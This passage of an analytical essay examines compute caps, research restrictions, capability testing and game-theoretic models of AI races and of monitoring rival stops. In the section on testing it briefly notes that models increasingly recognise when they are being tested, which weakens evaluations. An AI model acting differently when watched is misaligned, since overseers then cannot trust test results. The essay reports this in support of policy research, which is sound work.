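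To keep a capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap as algorithms improved. The next table applies the sixfold rate to a model that initially needs 10^26 operations, or about six months on 10,000 H100s.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a six-month run | What could house them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | A 10 MW site, which satellites usually find |
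| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 | A building with ordinary commercial chillers |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 | Three 12-metre containers |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 | Half a container |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 | One server |

On these assumptions, satellites stop being a reliable check within the first year. Koopmanschap and Barten give no timetable, but they also conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls.

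The cap might slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. The sixfold estimate comes from a period when developers had more and more computing power for experiments, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only in large models, which a developer under a cap could not easily test. Developers could still improve their methods at a smaller scale, and whoever did so fastest would reach each new capability first. A cap would therefore move much of the race from computing power to algorithms, and rivals could not tell who was ahead by counting chips. The Partial Test Ban Treaty had a similar effect when it moved nuclear testing underground.

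Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below 10^26 operations, which also raises a problem with the threshold at which a ban would start. Some of those models advanced the frontier, yet two of the four bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list begin at 10^27, more than ten times the compute those models used. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge an American company whose products they can buy and test, they are unlikely to do better with a secret run in a rival country, so a declaration needs to be backed by records from inside the data centre.

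### Restricting the research

If algorithms erode the cap, governments might restrict research on algorithms too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance. Scher's and Barnett's papers both build on a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher helped write that draft, and both researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

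The experiments themselves are often too small to detect. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

People are easier to track. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter for frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Of the 28 mechanisms in the paper, Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against secret projects. Whistleblower rewards and inspections both have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more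 than $2 billion since 2010. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Scher prefers to monitor known laboratories through automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do. Inspectors could also examine every training run on a large monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might still discover a better algorithm but would have trouble using it at scale.

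Scher guesses that if governments made such research a crime, the effort devoted to it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the factor of 36 in the worked example would take at least 20 years to overcome instead of two. Both the guess and the assumption of proportional slowing are speculative, but they show why a cap on computation would not work for long without limits on research.

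Automation threatens this part of the plan most. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, and experts can resign, talk or attract attention. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips. Scher therefore regards unknown data centres as the hardest problem, especially if capable AI researchers exist before an agreement begins. Automation also helps inspectors in one way, because they can monitor every step of an AI system's work without the legal and moral objections that monitoring a person would raise.

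Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at about this point. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a handful can run it. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A government that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it.

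Barnett sorts 15 ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. A state that refuses inspections can later accept them, but improvements in algorithms and the creation of dangerous models are almost impossible to undo. Nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing monitoring hardware now, before anyone has agreed to a halt. Barnett gives no date by which governments must act, and the argument depends on how soon AI can do research without people. But if Barnett is right, monitoring computing power becomes less useful as AGI approaches, when the temptation to race is likely to be greatest.

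### Testing the models

Inspectors could instead test what models can do, regardless of how developers built them. Scher suggests that during a halt, an unexplained rise in capability would be a sign that someone had broken the rules.

Such tests would have to be frequent. In a November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between quarterly tests. A developer whose best model managed 24-hour tasks at one test could have a model that managed 43-hour tasks just before the next. The factor would be about 1.2 between monthly tests and 10 between yearly ones. These figures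 describe development without an agreement. Under a halt, growth of 1.8 times in a quarter would be good evidence of a violation, but the inspectors would learn of it up to three months late.

A low score is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable. Nobody has a method for finding the upper limit of a model's abilities, and further training or better instructions may bring out abilities that the test missed. A high score is ambiguous too, because researchers cannot accurately predict a model's abilities from the computation, data and algorithms that went into it. Scher therefore treats test results as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a breach.

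Inspectors also need access to the model. A secret project will not provide it, and a company may not offer it for a model it keeps for internal use. Even with full cooperation, inspectors can test a finished model only after the training run, which Daley's agreement is meant to reveal in advance. By then the developer may already have copied the model.

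## What rivals know about each other when the winner takes all

Tests of AI capabilities would also show developers where they stand against one another. A developer that is behind might then give up, or a leader might discover a rival close behind and speed up. Formal models of technology races produce both outcomes. Which one occurs depends largely on how much the winner gains and how likely the leader is to win.

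### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

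A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so the payoff is winner-takes-all. The model does not represent time, so it cannot measure delay, but a team that chooses low safety is in effect racing.

What the teams know affects how much safety they give up. With two teams, the equilibrium choices (those that neither could improve on alone) are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

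- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability divided by 1 + e.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses its lead divided by e.

Suppose that µ is 2 and e is 1. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
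|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

In the first row, a leader that knows only its own capability of 1.6 expects to win and can choose a safety level of 0.8. Once it sees a rival at 1.5, it can choose a safety level of at most 0.1, the size of its lead, because the rival would overtake it if it took more precautions. In the second row, the same leader sees that it is far ahead and takes every precaution. Public knowledge therefore helps when the gap is wide and harms when it is narrow, and with these numbers the harm is larger on average.

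If neither team knows even its own capability, the risk is zero in every row. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by slightly less than five percentage points, too little to justify the extra danger. Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance was realistic in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now measure their own progress closely, so the useful comparison is between private and public knowledge.

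That comparison depends on the values of µ and enmity and on the number of teams. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent with public knowledge and 56 per cent with private knowledge. With five teams and the original values of µ and enmity, the risk is 60 per cent when nobody knows anything and about 67 per cent with either private or public knowledge, so disclosure makes almost no difference.

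### How reliably a lead wins

In this model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states choose their safety as before, and each state's performance is its capability minus its safety. A better performance now only improves the odds:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance)).

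The number m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is zero, the result is a coin toss. In the limit as m grows, the state with the better performance always wins, as in the older model.

The case of two equally capable states that can see each other shows why m matters. Let enmity be 1. If one state cuts its safety slightly, it bears the extra risk in the half of cases it wins. Its chance of winning rises by m/4 times the cut, and each additional win is worth its safety level, s. The extra risk and the gain from winning more often balance when 1/2 = (m/4) × s, so s = 2/m.

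| Decisiveness, m | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety of two equal rivals | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 | 90% |

Across all possible pairs of states, public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues solved the public case numerically. In the example they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer when decisiveness (m) is 6. At that level a lead of 0.1 wins only 65 per cent of the time, so private information can be safer even when a small lead does not guarantee a win.

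When decisiveness is high, private information is dangerous if the winner is weak, which happens only when both states are weak. The danger with public information arises when the states are close in capability, which is much more common. If each state's capability is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 10, there is a 1 per cent chance that both are below 1, but a 19 per cent chance that they are within 1 of each other.

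As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, public information quickly becomes safer. A small cut in safety has the greatest effect on who wins when the contest is close, so the temptation to cut corners shrinks fastest there. A state that cannot see its rival expects a wider gap on average, so its odds of winning barely change at first and it adjusts its safety more slowly.

Historical cases illustrate both effects, though none tests them. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by bluffing. The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that openness might have prevented the rush. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.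 When the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind, they hurried to launch a satellite of their own four months later. This was the opposite of the effect that Emery-Xu and colleagues expect from openness about a wide gap.

Decisiveness may also increase during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent far more money on speeding up the work. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is safer in the early stages and private knowledge in the final ones. Their model keeps decisiveness fixed within each race, so they infer this by comparing different races. If the same holds for AI, the kind of disclosure that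 calms rivals now could make them race harder near the end.

Both models cover what rivals know about each other's capabilities in a race without an agreement. Verifying that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit can reveal less. If an inspector reported only that the rival was complying, as some of the hardware checks are meant to do, neither side would learn from the report how close the race was.

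### Near and distant finish lines

The distance to the goal matters even when rivals' information stays the same. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides a race into rounds and simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Developing safely costs 1 per round. In one set of examples, unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. Two competitors share a market income of 4 per round, and the first to finish wins 10,000.

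Suppose that a developer who is always unsafe has a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. Monitors catch unsafe work in one round out of ten, and the developer then loses that round's income. The payoff formulas give these average earnings per round:

| A developer's choice and its rival's | Finish after 100 safe rounds | Finish after one million safe rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51 | 1.0 |
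| Unsafe against safe | 61 | 0.87 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 31 | 0.80 |

Developers again face a prisoner's dilemma when the finish is near. When it is distant, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's earnings, so safety is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the near race at this speed, the dilemma arises when the risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent. The simulated developers come to favour safety only when the risk is above 78 per cent.

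Han and colleagues also included a reciprocal strategy, which is safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. This works in a long race because an unsafe rival gets only one round of advantage before the reciprocal developer copies it. In a short race, the reciprocal developer is always one round behind and wins none of the prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines the related problem of rivals that can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay.

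In this model, better monitoring does not remove the incentive to be unsafe in a short race. Even if monitors caught every unsafe round, an unsafe developer facing a safe one would earn 60 per round, compared with 51 if both were safe. Detection takes away the income from ordinary products but does not affect the final prize. The same penalty is much more effective in a long race, where ordinary income matters most. In a short race, a monitor would need the power to delay or disqualify the offender.

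The simulation represents two states poorly because it contains 100 developers who learn by imitation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version, in which development was less unsafe when a few developers had many more connections than the rest. Regulators might then influence the whole population through a few companies, but this helps little when the race has only two serious competitors.

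### A leader that pauses and a laggard that sprints

So far the rivals have differed only by chance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, models a race between two states, one known to be ahead of the other. Each state chooses once, either to race, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or to pause and make its AI fully safe. A state that pauses can still win, but its odds fall if its rival races.

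Suppose that the winner takes everything, decisiveness is 10 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both moved at the same pace. Suppose also that a safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster −2. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Allowing for the risk of disaster, racing is worth 0.21 to the laggard and pausing 0.12, so it races. The leader expects this but still pauses, because pausing is worth 0.51 to it and racing would be worth only 0.45.

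Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. With these odds, it occurs when disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. Both states race below that range and pause above it.

Equal rivals race if the cost is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and above 8.9 each would pause regardless. The middle range is a coordination game, so monitoring can help there. In Subversion, however, the laggard races because it already knows that the leader has paused.

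*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of risky technology races, concludes that when rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a laboratory version of Han's race took more risks when they were behind.

The New Indian Express concluded from the Leuven model that subversion ends when the laggard becomes more worried about catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas partly support this. A wider lead makes the laggard slightly more willing to gamble, because it has less to lose by racing. But if its normal chance of winning was below 1 per cent, sprinting could raise that only to about 3 per cent, so chip controls might make the gamble less dangerous without preventing it.

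Reducing the winner's advantage works more directly. If the loser of a safe race kept 30 per cent of the value of victory, the laggard in the example would stop racing once the harm from a disaster exceeded about 2.2, instead of 3.6. Much therefore depends on whether the winner of the AI race would take everything.

### Would the winner really take everything?

Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins amounts to assuming a maximum prize. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express.

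The strongest support for this view is that AI may improve itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a small lead might then grow very quickly. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could locate a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. A state with such a system could threaten its rival without fear of nuclear retaliation and might prevent anyone else from catching up.

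The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. According to Rendall and colleagues, he expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that there is no finish line. In their view, a lasting military victory would require the leader to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or force it into permanent submission. Otherwise, the contest continues and the laggard keeps learning.

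They also argue that AI knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, without fully explaining how it worked. The release alone showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of a leader's model, a method called distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had done this to its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

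Some technologies leak much less. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because those industries depend on large factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. They also accept that self-improvement could produce a lasting lead in AI, but they doubt it would, since they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

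Leaks make winning less valuable, which reduces the incentive to race. But they also keep rivals close together, and when a small lead is decisive, close rivals take the greatest risks. If knowledge leaks until just before the finish and then stops, competitors could be almost level at the most dangerous point.

If nothing stayed secret, the racing could disappear. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, all three would slow to the pace of the common rule, because no laboratory could get ahead and each would bear the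 full danger that its own research created.

This differs from making capabilities public. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, equal teams race because a little extra speed puts one in front, whereas in Gan's model they remain equal however hard they work. Gan also assumed the 18 months and set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. Real releases come late and leave much out, and complete openness would give dangerous capabilities to many others.

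Racing may not be sensible even when the winner takes all. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but argue that this advantage makes a race self-defeating, because the race increases the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. On their account, states that put survival first are in a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

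The most useful evidence on the size of the prize would be how long a follower takes to match each of the leader's advances. If that time stays at a few months while AI takes over more of the research, knowledge is still leaking. If it lengthens even though the follower has enough chips and electricity, the leader's advantage is probably compounding. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they could not learn from American models suggests that leaks now matter a great deal.

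A constant delay between leader and follower could still matter more if AI progress sped up. At the rate METR measured in late 2026, a lead of six and a half months means the leader's models can handle tasks about 3.5 times as long as the follower's can. If progress were twice as fast, the same lead would mean tasks about 12 times as long. Evidence on whether each improvement in AI research makes the next one easier or harder would therefore help settle the dispute over self-improvement.

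Evidence of a lasting economic advantage will be easier to obtain than evidence of a military one. If customers keep switching between suppliers and prices fall toward costs, being first brings little lasting profit. The crucial military question is whether AI can find or disable nuclear forces faster than their owners can protect them, and states have strong reasons to keep the answer secret.

So far the evidence favours Arbel and Tokson, since rivals have matched many leading AI advances within months. But it comes mostly from a period when people did most of the research and companies released their best models, and the winner-takes-all argument is about what happens after that. A regular public measure of the gap between leaders and followers could show whether the argument was proving right, but if it was, close rivals would also learn from the measure exactly when to race.

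## Stopping when a rival's stop is seen late

The rivals in these models observe each other's capabilities. Monitoring can also show whether a rival has stopped, which matters to a developer that would stop only if others did too. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 if he would support a pause that every company and country joined, and answered "I think so". Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

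In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that never meant to stop could easily say the same. But two developers might both prefer to stop and still keep racing because neither will stop first.

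Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, work out when this happens. Their model has two firms, though they think it may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm starts at a capability of zero and advances at a fixed rate of one unit per unit of time until it stops for good, so its capability equals the time it has spent racing.

While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard of such a disaster depends only on the frontier, which is the capability of the leading firm. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

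### The ceiling

A firm that is level with its rival and expects the rival to stand still can raise all its future profits by some proportion by advancing a little further, but it risks losing them. If the proportional gain is 0.8 per unit of time and the hazard is 0.5, advancing for a hundredth of a unit raises future profits by 0.8 per cent, with a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, so the firm continues. The ceiling is the first point where the gain no longer exceeds the hazard.

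Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees the other's stop immediately, and each knows that the other is rational, neither will go past the ceiling. The proof begins with a firm at the ceiling whose rival has already stopped, at the same level or lower. Any further advance would now bring less than the danger costs, so it stops at once. (This uses an assumption that advancing is never more profitable, in proportion, against a weaker rival than against a stronger one.)

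Suppose two firms reach the ceiling together. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and, now in the position just described, stop too. Stopping therefore secures a firm's present profits. The best it could hope for by continuing is to pull ahead while its rival stands still, and at the ceiling even that is worth less than stopping, so both firms stop. The same reasoning works for any number of firms, because each knows that if it stops, another will follow.

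In one of their examples, the firms divide a market. A firm's share depends on its lead by the same formula that gives the odds of victory in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a contest weight, γ, in place of decisiveness. A lead of one unit brings 73 per cent of the market when γ is 1 and 95 per cent when γ is 3. A firm's own progress also makes its products more valuable, at a rate β. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ. Two level firms then have a proportional gain of β + γ/2, and

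ceiling = (1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2) / λ₀].

There is also a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left zero. Every equilibrium under perfect monitoring takes the frontier at least that far. With β at 0.3, κ at 0.4 and λ₀ at 0.2, the formulas give these values:

| Contest weight, γ | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
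| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 98% |

The hazard in this example is invented, so the percentages are not forecasts, but they show that perfect monitoring can end a race without making it safe. The firms count a disaster only as lost profit, and they will accept great danger when a small lead wins many customers.

Both firms would do better to stop at 1.0, whatever γ is. While they advance together, each keeps half the market and gains only the 0.3 from better products, and beyond 1.0 the hazard is higher than that. But watching each other isn't enough to make them stop there. If γ is 1 and one firm stops at 1.0, the other sees it, continues alone to about 2.3 and takes nearly four fifths of the market. To stop at 1.0, the firms would need an enforceable agreement.

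In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot, a steep contest ends before its ceiling if γ is above about 1.8, with one firm stopping before the other. If γ is 3 and the firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1, the first stops at about 3.9 and the second between 4.2 and 4.3. The first firm keeps only about a quarter of the market. It accepts this because a rival that already has most of the customers has little left to win and soon stops as well, which ends the danger. The frontier still goes further than when γ is 1, where both firms stop at 3.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 78 to about 89 per cent.

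The ceiling exists only if the hazard eventually exceeds the gain. If the hazard stayed at 0.25 forever, better products alone would justify continuing, and neither firm would stop, no matter how well it could see the other.

### When news of a stop is slow

It takes time to confirm that a rival has stopped, so Fudenberg and Koh add a random detection lag that averages 1/ω, where ω is the rate at which news arrives. The news is always true, but it doesn't reveal when the rival stopped. Until news arrives, the rival may still be racing or may already have stopped.

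During the lag, a firm that stops first falls behind its rival and loses some of its profits to it. The danger also continues, because the frontier is still advancing.

To isolate the effect of the lag, Fudenberg and Koh use a second example with a constant hazard, λ, of 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate a of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate b of 0.25, and the discount rate r is 0.1. The hazard exceeds the gain from the beginning, so the ceiling is zero. Firms with perfect monitoring would therefore stop at once, which means any racing in this example is due to the lag.

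Values in this example are multiples of what a firm currently earns per unit of time. If both firms stop now, each has a safe future worth 1/r, or 10. If both race forever, each firm's expected earnings before the disaster are worth 1/(r + λ − a + b), or 1.18. The next table compares stopping first with stopping second. A firm that stops first does so while its rival is still racing, and the rival stops when it learns of this. A firm that stops second keeps racing from the moment its rival stops until it learns of the stop.

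| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

With an average lag of 20, a firm that expects its rival to race until it hears otherwise gets 1.07 by stopping and 1.18 by racing forever. Each firm therefore keeps racing because it expects the other to, and disaster is certain, even though both would have been far better off stopping together.

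The two values are equal when the detection rate is

r × a / (λ − a + b) = 1/15.

If news travels faster than this, at every moment a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in this example the race then ends in finite time in every equilibrium. If news travels more slowly, the firms could race forever, but they might still stop together if each expected the other to.

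An average lag of 15 is long in a race where disaster comes after one unit of time on average. The rival has only a one in 16 chance of seeing the stop before the disaster, but a safe future is worth so much more than a doomed race that this chance is enough to make stopping first worthwhile. The result depends heavily on patience. If the firms discounted the future ten times as steeply, the longest tolerable lag would fall from 15 to 1.5. Doubling the hazard would raise it from 15 to 35, because danger reduces the value of never stopping more than it reduces the value of stopping first.

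### Who stops first

Faster news removes one problem, but each firm would still like the other to stop first. At every lag in the table, stopping second is worth more than stopping first, because the second firm gains ground before it learns that the first has stopped. This is a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes the other will give in.

How long they hold out depends on what there is to win. When detection is fast, the advantage of stopping second is roughly

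(a + b) / (r × ω),

which is 7.5 times the average lag. While both firms race, each loses about (λ − a + b)/r, also 7.5, per unit of time. A firm that waits much longer than the average lag for its rival to give in is therefore likely to lose more than it could gain.

This is why the frontier passes the ceiling by an expected distance of order 1/ω. Once detection is fast, cutting the lag to a tenth of its length also cuts the upper limit on the overshoot to about a tenth. Even short lags carry some danger, because in this example an overshoot of 0.1 means roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

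The general proof also requires that the hazard stay below some fixed limit and that a racing rival always reduce a firm's profits by at least a certain amount. The proof therefore doesn't cover the market example, where the hazard grows without limit. Outside the constant-hazard example, detection must also be faster than a second threshold, which may be stricter than the first.

Confirming a real stop may take longer than the speed of monitoring devices suggests. Kimpson's monitor needed only seconds, but it was attached to a known chip. Confirming that a rival has stopped also means searching for hidden data centres, and the result may never be as certain as the signal in the model.

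### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that if it stops, its rival will stop too once it finds out. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops, though a developer that simply did not believe in the danger would behave the same way. Trust in this model is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

In the constant-hazard example with an average lag of 2, every equilibrium is a race that never ends if trust is below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, two rational firms may stop together immediately or race for ever, depending on what each expects. Above 17 per cent, they can no longer both expect to race for ever, because a firm that expected this would do better to stop first, but they still may not stop together immediately.

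In this last zone, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most

(threshold odds / actual odds)²,

where the odds are the probability that a rival is rational divided by the probability that it is not. At 50 per cent trust, the limit is about 4 per cent. It applies only when both firms really are rational. If one of them is crazy, it carries the frontier on until disaster comes.

These thresholds are low because a safe future is worth 10 and a race only 1.18, so a firm will gamble on a small chance that its rival is rational. As monitoring improves, the thresholds move in opposite directions. The next table shows why, for firms with about 8 per cent trust (odds of 0.09).

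| Average detection lag | Stop at the same time as a rational rival | Wait for news that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.33 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

When the lag before a firm sees its rival stop is 3.3, two rational firms can both stop on an agreed date. Waiting to check that the other has stopped is too dangerous because the news takes so long to arrive. Stopping on the date is worth 1.51 to each firm, while waiting to check is worth 1.45.

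At a lag of 1, a firm gets 1.65 by racing past the agreed date and stopping once it has proof that its rival has stopped. Each firm prefers this to stopping on the agreed date, but if both wait for proof, no one stops. Neither firm will stop first, because that is worth only 1.07, while racing for ever is worth 1.18. Better monitoring has therefore removed the early stop, and every equilibrium now leads to disaster.

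When the average lag is 0.33, news of a stop arrives fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first. A rational rival will soon follow, so stopping first is worth 1.27, more than racing for ever. The firms can now stop one after the other, but with so little trust, the limit on the chance that two rational firms race for ever is still 66 per cent. At this level of trust, the damage begins when the average lag falls below 2.3 and ends when it falls below 0.56.

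With these numbers, faster detection does this kind of damage only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Firms with more trust than that pass directly from the zone where they may stop together to the one where going first is worthwhile. With less than 5 per cent trust, they race for ever even if they see a rival's stop immediately. The range also depends on the firms' patience. If they discounted the future ten times as steeply, it would run from about 31 to 48 per cent, levels of trust that are easier to imagine between real competitors.

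A government that wanted to use monitoring to support an agreed stopping date would therefore have to consider how much the monitoring improves. A modest improvement might encourage each side to wait for proof that the other has complied, while a larger one would make it safe to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this reversal can occur under their assumptions, but nobody has measured the hazard, the lag or the level of trust in the AI race closely enough to tell which effect a given improvement would have.

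### If the loser gets nothing

In this model, a firm that stops first falls behind but keeps earning. Even if its rival learns of the stop late, the rival still stops, and the first firm keeps whatever profits remain. It is never too late for the rival to respond, because no lead is large enough to end the contest.

In a winner-takes-all race, a rival that kept going for a few months might reach AGI, and the news that it hadn't stopped would arrive too late to matter. The long lags that firms tolerate in the constant-hazard example are therefore probably too optimistic for such a race. The market example gets closer to such a race as γ rises. The ceiling then rises without limit, but slowly, because doubling the proportional gain adds only 1.7 to it.

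Another assumption is that the danger ends when development does. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that remains at its last level after both firms have stopped. Stopping then prevents only a further increase, so it is worth less. For two level firms, the ceiling becomes the point where

proportional gain = rate at which the hazard is rising / (r + hazard).

In the market example with r at 0.1, the right side never exceeds 0.4. When γ is 1, the gain is 0.8, so the two sides are never equal and the proof no longer gives any limit on the race. Barnett fears that existing models will remain dangerous because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. If so, seeing a rival stop may do much less to persuade a developer to stop too.

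The results on slow detection and trust also cover only two firms. With more rivals, the first firm to stop would have to hope that they all heard about it and were rational. And because stopping is final, a firm cannot threaten to start again if its rival cheats. Such threats sustain restraint in the repeated games of Abraham and colleagues. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later model by Fudenberg and Koh, lets firms slow down, pause and resume.

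The firms develop at full speed from the start. If they hold back at all, they do so at the end, when the hazard outweighs the profit from another advance. This is the reverse of final-stage racing. Monitoring affects only where the firms stop, not how fast they get there. They have no reason to sprint at the end because there is no finish line, whereas a race to AGI may offer its largest prize at the level of capability where these firms would be ready to stop.

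## Capabilities kept inside the company

A developer that judges its rivals by their products learns only how capable they were some time earlier. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, explain that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Monitoring that covers only released models detects new capabilities at least that late, and it misses any model the company never releases.

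### What outsiders could see in 2026

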